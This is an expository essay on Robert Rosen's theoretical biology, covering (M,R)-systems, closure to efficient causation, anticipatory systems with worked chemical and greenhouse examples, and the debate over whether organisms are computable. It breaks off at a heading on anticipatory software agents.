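# Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems and their bearing on agency and AI

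## Relational biology, models and the self-repairing cell, 1958–1978

Robert Rosen (1934–1998) was an American theoretical biologist who spent forty years studying what makes an organism alive. His main contributions are a theory of anticipatory systems, which adjust their present behavior to the predictions of an internal model, and an abstract account of the cell as a system that makes and replaces its own working parts. He developed the account of the cell first, in papers he began publishing in 1958. Rosen took his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1959 under the mathematical biologist Nicolas Rashevsky, moved to Buffalo, New York, in the 1960s, and worked at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia from 1975 until he retired in 1994.

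Rashevsky spent the 1930s and 1940s applying physics to cells and nerves. He later proposed instead to "keep the organization and throw away matter", an approach he called relational biology (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026, *Genealogies of organizational closure*). The idea was to study how an organism's functions depend on one another before asking what carries them out. An amoeba and a horse, for example, both take in food, transform it and expel waste, and each step depends on the one before. Rashevsky hoped to find a single chart of such dependencies that would fit every organism.

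Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, notes that different types of cell use much the same channels and pumps for calcium signaling, yet their calcium levels rise and fall in very different patterns, so the pattern must depend on how the parts interact. But he doubts that this is a reason to ignore the parts. Researchers who infer gene networks from data often cannot tell which gene acts on which, and some have had to put the chemistry back into their models to find out.

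### What counts as a model

A diagram of a cell's functions that leaves out the chemistry looks like a poor model of the cell, so Rosen needed to explain what a model is. He called his account the modeling relation and treated it mathematically in his 1978 book *Fundamentals of Measurement and Representation of Natural Systems*.

A cup of coffee cooling on a desk illustrates Rosen's modeling relation. The cup is the natural system, and heat flows out of it because the coffee is hotter than the room. The formal system is a rule about numbers, here that the temperature gap between coffee and room halves every ten minutes. Encoding turns measurements into numbers the rule can use, say 80 °C for the coffee and 20 °C for the room. Inference applies the rule, so over twenty minutes the gap falls from 60 to 30 and then to 15, which puts the coffee at 35. Decoding turns that number into a prediction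 that a thermometer in the cup will read 35 °C. The modeling relation holds if the temperature measured after twenty minutes matches the prediction, and if predictions from other starting temperatures also match.

The agreement between a model and its system covers only what someone can measure. A measuring instrument lumps together all the states that produce the same reading, as Guénin--Carlut (2026) explains in *A Tale of Two Principles*, so Rosen defined a model as a match between two systems' behavior under a chosen set of measurable quantities. A good model can therefore stop being one. For example, the usual law of motion for a pendulum fails once friction wears through the string, because what happens next depends on a quantity that the law left out.

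Rosen also required a model to reflect the causes of the behavior it predicts. A table of the coffee's temperature, recorded every minute, gives the right answer at twenty minutes, but nothing in it corresponds to heat leaving the cup, and it is useless once the cup goes out into the snow. Rosen called this a simulation, because it reproduces behavior without reflecting what causes it. The usual example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles riding on circles (epicycles) to predict the positions of the planets for more than a thousand years, although no physical cause drives a planet round an epicycle. A simulation can predict very well, but Gatherer and Galpin (2013) note in *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* that when it goes wrong, its user may have no idea why. Siekmann illustrates the contrast with two papers by Alan Turing. The imitation game of 1950 is simulation, because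 it tests only whether a machine's conversation passes for a person's. The 1952 theory of how patterns form in embryos is a model, because it explains the patterns by two chemicals that react and spread at different speeds.

The distinction is clear in the examples but much less clear in practice. Siekmann objects that nobody can verify that a formal system has captured the causes in a natural one, because another model with quite different assumptions may fit the same observations. An intervention, such as moving the cup into the snow, can show that an account of the causes is wrong, but not that it is right. Most applied mathematicians therefore treat a model as an argument for a hypothesis, and Rosen's standard as an ideal at best.

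### Metabolism, repair and replication

To talk about causes in a cell, Rosen borrowed a vocabulary from Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of answer to the question of why something is so. Two of them do most of the work here. The material cause is the stuft that a process transforms, such as the sugar in a reaction. The efficient cause is what carries out the transformation, such as the enzyme. (The formal cause is the pattern that fixes which transformation takes place, and the final cause is what the transformation is for.)

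The (M,R)-system, short for metabolism–repair system, starts by treating an enzyme as a mathematical function. The enzyme glucokinase takes in glucose and ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and gives out glucose 6-phosphate and ADP. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, show how Rosen gathered thousands of such reactions into one large function,

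f: A → B, with f(a) = b,

where A is the set of possible inputs from the environment and B the set of possible products. In Aristotle's terms, a is the material cause of b and f is its efficient cause.

Enzymes do not last. They degrade, and in a growing cell they would become diluted even if they did not, as *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* points out. Something therefore has to keep making f out of what the cell has to hand, which is b. Rosen called it repair, although replacement would be a better word:

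Φ: B → H(A,B), with Φ(b) = f.

H(A,B) is the set of permitted maps from A to B, that is, the set of metabolisms the cell could have, so the output of Φ is a function. But whatever carries out Φ wears out too. A second repairer could replace it, a third could replace the second, and so on without end. Unlike a machine, an organism has no outside mechanic to end this regress.

Rosen's way out was a third map, which he called replication. (The name misleads, because it has nothing to do with cells dividing.) It makes the repair map out of the metabolism:

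β: H(A,B) → H(B,H(A,B)), with β(f) = Φ.

On its own this only moves the problem back a step, since something must now make β. Rosen first claimed in *A Relational Theory of Biological Systems II* (1959) that the cell already has β, in the form of b. Applying each permitted repair map Φ to a fixed product b gives a metabolism Φ(b). This defines a map, called evaluation at b, from repair maps to metabolisms, the opposite direction to β. If evaluation at b is one-to-one, meaning that no two permitted repair maps build the same metabolism from b, it has an inverse. Given f, the inverse returns the only repair map that builds f from b. That inverse is β, and since b alone determines it, Rosen identified β with b.

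*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) summarizes the scheme as B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f), and β = B. The regress stops because the system has already made the last item, β. Metabolism f makes b; b, acting as β, makes Φ from f; and Φ makes f from b. The system thus produces all of its own efficient causes. Rosen later called this property closure to efficient causation, and in his 1991 book *Life Itself* he made it the definition of an organism.

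A cell that is closed in this sense still needs matter and energy from outside, and *Naturalizing relevance realization* stresses that a closed organization can exist only where such a flow drives it. The cell can also still be destroyed. If f disappears entirely, no more b appears, Φ has nothing to work on, and the cell cannot restart itself. Rosen had already shown in 1958 that a system of this kind always contains at least one component that it cannot restore once it is gone.

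### A finite example

Everything depends on the one-to-one condition, and a very small case shows why. Let A contain a single input, a, and let B contain two products, 0 and 1. There are two metabolisms: f₀ turns a into 0, and f₁ turns a into 1. The cell runs f₁, so b = 1. A repair map assigns a metabolism to each product, and three of the possible ones are these:

| Repair map | Builds from product 0 | Builds from product 1 |
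|---|---|---|
| Φ₀ | f₁ | f₀ |
| Φ₁ | f₀ | f₁ |
| Φ₂ | f₁ | f₁ |

Suppose first that the cell permits only Φ₀ and Φ₁. Evaluating them at b = 1 gives the right-hand column, where f₀ and f₁ each appear once, so the evaluation has an inverse β, with β(f₁) = Φ₁. The loop then closes, because f₁ makes 1 from a, the product 1 gives the β that recovers Φ₁ from f₁, and Φ₁ rebuilds f₁ from 1. Inverting evaluation at 0 would use the middle column and send f₁ to Φ₀ instead, so the product determines β.

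If we also permit Φ₂, the right-hand column contains f₁ twice. Φ₁ and Φ₂ both rebuild the working metabolism from product 1, and they differ only in what they would do with product 0. Knowing f₁ is no longer enough to choose between them, so the inverse fails. It must fail whenever there are more permitted repair maps than metabolisms.

Rosen overstated his result in 1959 when he wrote that replication followed from his formalism without new assumptions, since the same paper makes it depend on there being only one suitable repair map. He never published an example. Letelier and colleagues supplied one nearly fifty years later, using the integers from 0 to 11 with arithmetic modulo 12. In their system, a metabolism multiplies its input by a fixed number c, and a repair map with number k turns the product b into the metabolism that multiplies by bk. With input 5 and c = 7, the product is 35,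 which is 11 modulo 12, and only k = 5 rebuilds the metabolism. With input 5 and c = 2, the product is 10, and both k = 5 and k = 11 work. With input 4 and c = 5, the product is 8, and no repair map works.

The example answered Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman's 2002 argument that the inverse Rosen needed could not exist even formally. It also showed how much Rosen had left out, since the system permits only 12 metabolisms out of nearly nine trillion maps from the set to itself. Rosen sometimes wrote as though every map were allowed, but then his result is false for any system large enough to be interesting.

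Siekmann goes further and argues that there was nothing to prove. In the three-map case above, one can simply declare that β(f₁) = Φ₁ and attach that β to the product 1. No mathematical rule forbids this, and it makes the evaluation maps unnecessary. He concludes that closure to efficient causation is a postulate about organisms, which biologists should test, and does not follow from the architecture of (M,R)-systems. He seems to be right about the mathematics. Rosen's version also requires someone to decide which maps are permitted, and only facts about real cells could justify that decision.

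### From the diagram to the cell

Real cells proved hard to fit to the scheme, partly because of Rosen's style. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) calls it puzzling that he never worked through a case in chemical notation. The biology of the 1950s also contributed. According to López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, Rosen drew on the hypothesis that each gene makes one enzyme, which biologists now regard as far too simple. The greatest difficulty is β. Rosen's argument requires a product of metabolism to also make the repair machinery, and it is not obvious which molecule that would be.

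Letelier and colleagues tried a toy chemistry of three reactions: s and t combine into st, s and u into su, and st and u into stu. The products must also serve as the catalysts, and there are 27 ways to assign them. The group ruled out every assignment in which a reaction is catalyzed by its own product or ingredient, and one more in which stu catalyzes nothing. Three remained, and in all three the network makes its own catalysts. But β requires a metabolism to have only one repair arrangement, and this one has three, so β fails just as it did when Φ₂ was added to the table.

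So a chemical network can replace all of its catalysts and still not meet Rosen's condition. Letelier and colleagues argue that the condition is worth keeping because an organism has no outside agency to tell it which catalyst to replace, so its network must encode that information unambiguously. This argument is not compelling. A cell needs its catalysts to reappear, and it is not clear why it should matter that a different set could have supported the same reactions.

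In 2021 the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr offered a way around the problem with his (F,A)-system, which divides the cell's work differently, into fabrication and assembly. Fabrication is ordinary metabolic chemistry, which makes and breaks strong (covalent) bonds and strings amino acids into chains. In assembly, weaker forces fold those chains into working proteins and join proteins into larger structures. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) adds the scheme's third process, maintaining the fluid inside the cell, which depends mainly on membrane proteins that pump ions in and out.

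These processes depend on one another. Enzymes build the chains, which fold into enzymes and pumps if the fluid has the right salt content, and the pumps maintain that salt content. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) quotes a description of the cell that names the enzymes, the internal fluid and the membrane transporters as the same three efficient causes. Each comes from inside the cell, so the loop closes, and there is no need to identify a molecule that acts as the inverse of an evaluation map.

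In the notation of López-Díaz and colleagues, the single metabolism f splits into two parts. One part, f₁, makes the products B according to a separate set of instructions, I. The other, f₂, makes Φ from its own raw material, D. Because f₂ makes Φ directly, the model no longer needs the one-to-one condition. The instructions are a formal cause, as a gene's sequence is, and they can change while the loop stays intact. This gives the model heritable variation and thus a route to evolution, which Rosen's original diagram lacked.

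The scheme stretches the idea of an efficient cause. An enzyme carries out a reaction in a fairly plain sense, whereas a salt solution is more like a condition under which folding happens. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define the term to include any local process or constraint that brings about a transformation, so the fluid qualifies under their definition. They also warn that such a diagram only proposes which parts of a cell play which roles, and that experiments on the cell have to settle whether they do. *The cell as a realization of the (M, R) system* calls earlier attempts at a match "notoriously problematic" and offers an alternative to Hofmeyr's model, keeping Rosen's replication map and looking for biochemical processes to fill that role.

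## The theory of anticipatory systems, 1972–1985

Rosen developed his theory of anticipation while working among political thinkers. In 1971–72 he was a visiting fellow at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, whose members included political scientists, economists, journalists and historians. They wanted to know how planning could go wrong, and on 16 May 1972 Rosen gave them a lecture called "Planning, Management, Policies and Strategies: Four Fuzzy Concepts". *Anticipation and dynamics* (Nadin, 2009) traces the main ideas of the later theory to this lecture. Rosen came to think that organisms, like planners, act on forecasts, and that a list of stimuli and responses therefore could not fully explain their behavior.

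Rosen wrote up the theory between January and June 1979, when he feared he would soon be unable to do research. The fear proved unfounded, but the book, *Anticipatory Systems*, did not appear until 1985. Mihai Nadin's introduction to the second edition (2012) mentions accounts that an old enemy of Rashevsky reviewed the manuscript and blocked it. The systems scientist George Klir published it as the first volume of a new series. Rosen left the 1979 text unchanged and added an appendix.

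### The definition

The book defines an anticipatory system as one containing "a predictive model of itself and/or its environment", which lets it change state now according to what the model predicts for later. Many people quote a different version, such as the one on FoAM's *Anticipatory Systems* web page. FoAM, an arts and research network, requires a model of the system "and of its environment". Both wordings come from Rosen. His 1985 preface has "and/or", as does the back cover, which his former student Aloisius Louie reproduces, but the foreword has "and". The "and" version would exclude Rosen's own main example, a chemical pathway that models part of itself and nothing outside.

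Rosen contrasted anticipatory systems with reactive systems, whose changes of state depend only on present and past states and inputs. In the foreword he says that, strictly speaking, an anticipatory system is one whose present change depends on future circumstances. Scientists had always ruled out such systems because a cause cannot come after its effect. Rosen solved this problem by making present change depend on a prediction of the future instead.

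### System, model and effectors

Poli (2014), in *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, starts with a system S that does not anticipate anything. A second system, M, is a model of S that runs faster than S, so the present state of M gives information about a later state of S. M must also be able to act on S, which it does through effectors, E, that change either S or its surroundings.

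For example, S could be a greenhouse on a cold night, E its heater, and M a small computer that takes the evening's temperatures and simulates the whole night in a second. At midnight the greenhouse is at 9 °C, but M predicts 2 °C by four in the morning, so the heater comes on.

For this to count as an anticipatory system, M must be inside the system, run ahead of S, and have effectors, without which its forecast would change nothing. S must also behave differently from how it would have without M. As a result, if the heater works, the greenhouse never reaches 2 °C and M's prediction doesn't come true. M predicts what S would do if left alone, so the way to check M is to switch off the heater and wait.

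Rosen set the goal, and with it when to act, by dividing the states of S into desirable and undesirable ones. The effectors do nothing until M's run enters an undesirable state, and then they act on S before S gets there. In the greenhouse, a gardener has decided that anything below 5 °C is undesirable. For a plant, natural selection presumably sets the division. The architecture explains how a system can act for the sake of a later state, but it leaves open whether the goal belongs to the system or to whoever built it.

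None of this breaks a causal law. The heater comes on at midnight because M has just computed a number from earlier measurements, and the temperature at four in the morning plays no part. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction for general readers, concludes that causality remains intact and that explanation by purpose is an integral part of science.

On this defense, however, S, M and E taken together change state according to present and past states alone, which is how Rosen describes a reactive system. He seems to have been aware of this, since he writes in his preface that a system with a good model behaves in many ways "like a true anticipatory system", and that the new paradigm extends the reactive one without replacing it. The difference between anticipatory and reactive systems must then lie in how they are organized. Some readers have taken him to mean more than this.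 Nadin, for example, gives Rosen's definition as a system "whose current state is determined by a future state", which leaves out the model and brings back the problem the model was meant to solve.

Some laws of physics also seem to refer to the future. Under the principle of least action, a thrown stone follows the path between its start and end points for which a quantity called the action is smallest (or at least does not change under small shifts of the path). This description uses the point where the stone will land, but the same path follows step by step from the stone's position and velocity at each moment, so the end point is only part of the physicist's description. The stone contains no model that could be removed to change its flight.

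### Feedforward and feedback

An ordinary thermostat works by feedback, switching the heater on only after the greenhouse has become too cold. The greenhouse with a model works by feedforward, acting on a disturbance it predicts. Eric Minch, then a graduate student, made this contrast central to his 1986 review of Rosen's book, and called the book radical and profound.

Only one other review appeared. Tibor Vámos, a Hungarian control scientist, found nothing new in the book. His criticism had some merit, since engineers already used feedforward. In the preface, however, Rosen locates the novelty in asking how relying on predictions affects a system as a whole, and in particular how such a system fails. He was not interested in how to build a good forecast, or even in whether the forecast was good.

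### A pathway that adjusts in advance

Rosen's worked example, forward activation, is a chain of chemical reactions in which the first substance also speeds up the last enzyme. *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) analyzes a short version, A₀ → A₁ → A₂ → A₃. The environment sets the level of A₀, and the cell needs to keep A₂ constant. Three enzymes work at rates k₁, k₂ and k₃, so that

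dA₁/dt = k₁A₀ − k₂A₁

dA₂/dt = k₂A₁ − k₃A₂.

The following numbers are illustrative. Let k₁ = 1, k₂ = 0.5 and the target for A₂ be 2. With A₀ = 1, the pathway is steady at A₁ = 2 and k₃ = 0.5. Now A₀ jumps to 3. A₁ begins to climb towards 6, and more A₂ is on its way. To hold A₂ at 2, the third enzyme must remove it exactly as fast as it arrives, which requires 2k₃ = 0.5A₁. Solving the first equation for A₁ then gives

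k₃(t) = 1.5 − e^(−0.5t).

| Time after the jump | A₁ | k₃ needed | A₂ if k₃ follows the formula | A₂ if k₃ stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.13 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 1.36 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.49 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Long run | 6.0 | 1.50 | 2 | 6.0 |

It is not enough for k₃ to end up at the right value. If it leapt straight to 1.5, the third enzyme would remove A₂ before the extra supply arrived, and A₂ would drop to about 1.2 before recovering. The timing has to be right as well, and that means k₃ must obey

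dk₃/dt = k₂(k₁A₀/2 − k₃),

where the 2 is the target. This is the sense in which the pathway contains a model of itself. The rule for the third enzyme includes the rates of the first two, and the 1996 paper shows that A₂ leaves its target whenever the rule fails to match the pathway.

The example fits the architecture less neatly than the greenhouse does. In these equations k₃ is always a quarter of A₁, so the model changes in step with the pathway, not ahead of it. The advantage comes from the signal, because A₀ acts on the third enzyme directly, while the extra material has to pass through A₁ first.

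### Temporal spanning

Suppose that k₁ later halves to 0.5, perhaps because the first enzyme has deteriorated, and that the rule for k₃ stays the same. A₀ is still 3, so k₃ stays at 1.5. But A₂ is now produced at half the old rate, so it settles at 1, half its target. Nothing in the pathway can correct this, because the third enzyme responds to A₀ and not to A₂.

A feedback rule has the opposite strengths. Let k₃ = 0.5 + (A₂ − 2), so that the third enzyme speeds up when A₂ rises above its target. When A₀ jumps to 3, A₂ drifts up to about 2.6, whereas feedforward kept it exactly on target. When k₁ then halves, A₂ settles at about 2.2, much closer to the target than the 1 reached under feedforward. Feedback can handle a change that nobody foresaw because it responds directly to the quantity it protects.

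Rosen called the limited period for which a fixed model stays good enough the model's temporal span, and the phenomenon temporal spanning. He thought every such period must end, because a natural system is open to influences that its model leaves out. How soon it ends depends on what changes. If k₂ had halved instead of k₁, A₂ would still have returned to 2 in the long run, and the error would have appeared only temporarily after each change in A₀.

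Rietman, Colt and Tuszynski (2011), in *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology*, describe the same weakness in cells and factories. Each subsystem works properly only within a range of inputs and outputs. If no signal returns from the process to update the model, then after some time T the model no longer fits, and the whole system can fail. Rosen's more surprising claim was that this can happen when no part is broken. In the pathway, a rate of 0.5 may be normal for the first enzyme, and the third enzyme follows its rule. A biochemist who tested each enzyme separately would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in how they match.

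Rosen applied this to aging. An organism contains many feedforward controls, each reliable for its own span of time. As these spans end, the controls act on predictions that no longer hold, and the organism declines even if no individual part is defective. In the more familiar view, aging comes from damage, including damage to the repair mechanisms. Rosen answered the regress of repairers in the cell with closure to efficient causation, but *Robustness during Aging* notes that he never applied this idea to aging.

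Rosen's account of aging offers a possible mechanism, supported by a general argument, but does not identify which controls fail in an old animal, or when. Repair is also a problem for the account. Rietman and colleagues suggest that cells avoid the drift by replacing worn parts, as in Rosen's (M,R)-systems, or by destroying the failing cell. Replacement would work well in the pathway, since a fresh copy of the first enzyme would bring k₁ back to 1 and the old rule would fit again. It would not help if k₁ had fallen because the surroundings had become colder. Rosen's mechanism therefore seems to need changes that replacing the parts cannot undo.

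### How planning goes wrong

Rosen answered the Center's question about planning in a similar way. He gave three sources of error: bad models, bad effectors and side effects. In the greenhouse, the model may underestimate how fast heat leaks through the glass, or the heater may stick.

In her preface to the second edition, Rosen's daughter Judith uses plants to illustrate bad models. Plants native to western New York begin to go dormant in August, when the days shorten. Many garden "annuals" are perennials from warmer places, and they keep flowering until the first frost kills them. Growers also get lilies to bloom for Easter by imitating the conditions that normally precede flowering. She argues that because plants can be fooled, they must contain models. This doesn't follow, since a fixed response to day length would be just as easy to fool.

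Side effects are harder to prevent, because they arise even when the model and the effectors are both good. Rosen argued that any structure has many functions, so an action meant to change one also changes the others. The heater keeps the frost out but dries the air, and the seedlings wilt. A second model could predict humidity and control a humidifier, but the damp air would encourage mold. A third model and a fan could deal with the mold, but the fan would cool the greenhouse. Each correction is another anticipatory system with its own side effects, and Rosen had no general way to stop this regress. In practice a gardener stops when the remaining side effects are tolerable, but the theory provides no criterion for judging when they are.

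### Bacteria that prepare for the next sugar

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* offers a test of whether very simple organisms anticipate. As it passes through a mammal's intestine, it meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported in *Nature* that the bacterium uses this order. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting lactose, which is an ordinary reaction, but it also switches on genes for digesting maltose before any maltose arrives. According to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*, this lets the bacteria skip the pause in growth that normally follows a change of sugar.

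Mitchell's group also examined bacteria that had grown in the laboratory with constant lactose. These had lost both the early response and its advantage, which suggests that making the maltose enzymes reduces fitness when no maltose follows. However, *Biological Prescience* points out that the group did not directly measure how quickly the bacteria produced the maltose enzymes under different sequences of sugars.

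Similar results exist for other microbes. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes yeast in which the stresses of early fermentation induce resistance to later ones, but not the reverse. This asymmetry matters because a general stress response would work in both directions. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, note that a microbe may take up more iron while iron is plentiful, which makes sense only as preparation for a shortage.

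Nadin cites the Weizmann experiments as support for Rosen. They show that a cell can change state now in a way that benefits it only later, and the constant-lactose bacteria show what happens without the link. But they do not show a model in the sense of Rosen's modeling relation. Lactose does not cause maltose to appear; the two sugars come in that order because of how the gut works, and nothing in the cell is known to correspond to the gut. By Rosen's standard this is closer to a simulation, which gives the right answer without reflecting the causes. The pathway's rule gives the right k₃ for any level of A₀ because it includes the rates that determine A₂. The link from lactose to the maltose genes carries no comparable information about how much maltose is coming, or when.

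*Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* looked for such responses across seven carbon sources and compares them to Pavlov's conditioning, with millions of years of evolution in the gut in place of training. They seem better described as evolved associations than as models. Rosen would probably have disagreed, since his preface says that most biological behavior is model-based, down to the level of molecules. But if an evolved association counts as a model, so does any inherited response to a cue that regularly comes before something important, and the difference between an anticipatory and a reactive system then depends largely on how the response evolved.

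## From 1985: the claim that organisms are not machines, and the first anticipatory software agents

In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen argued that an organism is not a machine and must have at least one model that no computer can run. A few years later, computer scientists at Lund University in Sweden used his definition of an anticipatory system as a design for computer programs. Rosen's argument conflicts with their work only if anticipation requires the closed organization that he found in organisms, and he left that question open.

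### The argument of *Life Itself*

Rosen's test for whether a computer can reproduce something was the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. He called a function simulable if such a machine, given any permitted input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. A mechanism, in his vocabulary, is a system whose models are all simulable. In outline, the argument is:

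1. Every model of a mechanism is computable.
2. A mechanism has one complete model, a finite list of states, and we can assemble it from separate models of the mechanism's smallest parts.
3. Each function of a mechanism therefore belongs to a part of its own. A part that does two jobs must consist of two smaller parts that do one job each.
4. An organism is closed to efficient causation. In the version Rosen used for the proof, the metabolism f does two jobs: it makes the products B from the inputs A, and it makes the repair map Φ from B.
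5. If the organism were a mechanism, f would split in two. Φ would then have to split as well, to make both halves of f, and something would have to make both halves of Φ. The splitting never ends, so the loop never closes.
6. An organism is therefore not a mechanism, and at least one of its models is noncomputable.

The conclusion also allows an organism to have many computable models. Aloisius Louie stressed in 2007 that Rosen had called life noncomputable but had not called artificial life impossible. On Rosen's view, someone might build an organism out of molecules, but a program could not be alive, because he counted every program as simulable.

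Louie's own version of the proof depends less on splitting parts. A model that reflects an organism's causes must contain a loop of inferences that matches the loop of efficient causes. Louie held that such a loop is impredicative, meaning it defines something in terms of a whole that already includes it, and that no algorithm can handle impredicative definitions.

### The critics and the replies

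In 2006 Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, attacked step 3, the claim that each function of a machine has its own part. They imagine two copies of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules), one running a machine and the other blank. A cell in the first copy helps carry out the machine's function. If the machine runs in the second copy instead and the first is blank, that cell still exists but has no function. Whether a cell has a function thus depends on the rest of the grid, so Rosen's rule fails for machines too, and its failure in organisms does not distinguish them from machines.

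A pocket calculator is a similar but simpler example. It can use one adding circuit for both addition and multiplication, and nobody could split that circuit into one part that adds and another that multiplies. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, also rejected the assumption behind step 2, that for mechanisms, taking a model apart is the exact reverse of putting one together. Louie dismissed their criticism as wrong and irrelevant, but the argument from impredicativity is the better reply because it doesn't need step 3.

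Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, went straight for the conclusion by writing down a closed loop that a computer can represent. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which any expression can serve as a function, an input or an output, and which can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. In this notation Rosen's loop is f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f and B(f) = Φ, and substituting the first and third into the second gives

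f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A)).

Programming languages routinely handle definitions like this one, in which f appears on both sides, although that circularity was supposed to rule out any algorithm. For any program G, a standard construction called the fixed-point operator produces an f for which f = G(f). Here G is the right-hand side, with f as its input. Mossio and colleagues use the same method to solve Rosen's other version, in which f has two roles.

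Their solution never produces any B. To run f, a computer has to replace it with the right-hand side, which begins with f again, so the computation never ends. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), who regard closure itself as uncontroversial, objected on this ground among others in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*. According to Gatherer and Galpin, Cárdenas and colleagues replied that Rosen called a function computable only if the computation stops. They also complained that the equations confuse B, everything the metabolism produces, with b, the part of it that acts as a catalyst.

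Mossio and colleagues had anticipated the point about halting. The standard theory of computation must include programs that run forever, because no universal machine exists for the halting programs alone. They accept that Rosen's proof might be formally correct under his narrower definition.

Even that seems too generous, because a loop of programs that halt is easy to write. For example, f can ignore its input and print the text of a program B, B can print the text of Φ, and Φ can print the text of f. Programmers write such loops as puzzles. Each program halts, and each can print any amount of other text besides the next program, so the difference between B and b is not an obstacle.

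The impredicativity argument is no stronger. Mossio and colleagues deny that Rosen's loop is impredicative, since its three terms refer to one another and not to a set that contains them. They add that impredicative systems can be computable. Their example is System F, a logical system that defines types by referring to the collection of all types. Computer scientists have based programming languages on it. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had defended Rosen on this ground, conceded in 2008 that impredicative definitions need not be noncomputable. The argument is still in use, however, and *Naturalizing relevance realization* stresses that the efficient causes of a cell are collectively impredicative.

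Rosen's defenders can still appeal to his distinction between a model and a simulation, and Mossio and colleagues agree with them on this point. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes the tape, and no program makes its own reading head. The three programs that print one another are text that the head works on, so they are material causes. Rubin and colleagues report that Rosen made the same objection to John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, which he thought confused efficient causes with material ones.

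If we accept this defense, no program could be a counterexample, but the claim is then about what makes the hardware rather than what an algorithm can compute. It also doesn't apply only to organisms. A greenhouse with a heater and a fan has two efficient causes, while the computer that simulates it has one, so by this standard the greenhouse has no computable model either.

### A loop that lives or dies

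Gatherer and Galpin wanted to know whether biologists could compute anything useful about such a network, and did not dispute any step of the proof. They wrote the loop as three enzyme reactions in Bio-PEPA, a language for describing how molecules interact. They held A at 1,000 molecules and started with 1,000 of f and none of B or Φ. The numbers settled at about 495 of B, 286 of f and 577 of Φ. With other reaction rates, a simulation that included chance events came to a complete halt at time 500, although the averaged equations for the same rates predicted a steady state.

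Gatherer and Galpin call this life-like, but the balance is too delicate for a living cell. In their main example, B never breaks down. Solving the equations shows that the breakdown rate of Φ must then equal exactly 0.02426, a value the other rates determine. When they raised only the breakdown rate of f, from 0.05 to 0.07, no active steady state remained.

They declined to say they had refuted Rosen. Louie had already dismissed a similar version, built with circuit-simulation software, as only a simulation. Rosen had also held that systems like the (M,R)-system have no states, whereas every program passes through a sequence of them. Researchers sympathetic to Rosen have used computers anyway. Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández, Cárdenas and colleagues also ran a simple (M,R)-system in *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*.

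### Noncomputable agency as a conjecture

Recent work has moved from cells to minds. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, cite Rosen among those who proposed that life involves more than computation, but they do not examine his proof. They argue from agency, which they understand as a system's ability to decide, at least partly, what it does next. They reason that if computable mechanisms fix every step, an agent has nothing left to decide. They conjecture that organisms may use some noncomputable physical process, though only slightly, since too much disruption would destroy the order that keeps them alive.

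Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands's most concrete evidence comes from robotics. Researchers used an evolutionary search to design robot controllers directly on a chip of configurable transistors. The circuits worked, but they performed worse when moved to another chip, or even to another part of the same chip. Computable equivalents based on detailed analysis failed to reproduce the behavior. This shows that the circuits depended on fine physical details that the analysts had missed, but not that those details were noncomputable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands say only that computability is hard to imagine here.

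The argument about agency also confuses computability with determinism. Determinism seems to leave no room for a decision because earlier states fix later ones, but a noncomputable process could also fix them. A random process would break the chain of causes without giving the agent any control over the result.

### Does anticipation need closure?

None of this settles how closure relates to anticipation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier point out in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling* that Rosen hardly mentioned anticipation in *Life Itself* and never really connected it to (M,R)-systems.

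In a 2012 paper, "Anticipation in (M,R)-systems", Louie tried to connect them by looking for an anticipatory system inside the (M,R) diagram. If he is right, every organism in Rosen's sense anticipates. But an anticipatory system need not be an organism. A greenhouse with a computer and a heater qualifies as anticipatory, although it makes none of its own parts.

López-Díaz and colleagues aim to get both properties from one model by adding time to Hofmeyr's account of fabrication and assembly in the cell. Soto-Astorga and Letelier instead use the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana's idea of structural coupling, the process by which an organism and its surroundings change each other through repeated contact until they fit. They argue that this process makes an organism anticipatory, and that its regulatory network serves as the predictive model. Signals inside a cell take milliseconds to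 seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, while the relevant surroundings change over minutes to hours, so the network can run faster than the surroundings it models.

But speed alone is not enough for prediction. The electronics in an ordinary thermostat are also much faster than the room they control, and they predict nothing. Soto-Astorga and Letelier also require the model to preserve some relevant property of the system, such as its organization. This requirement brings anticipation closer to closure, but adds a condition that Rosen's 1985 definition lacks.

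### Agents that predict their own mistakes

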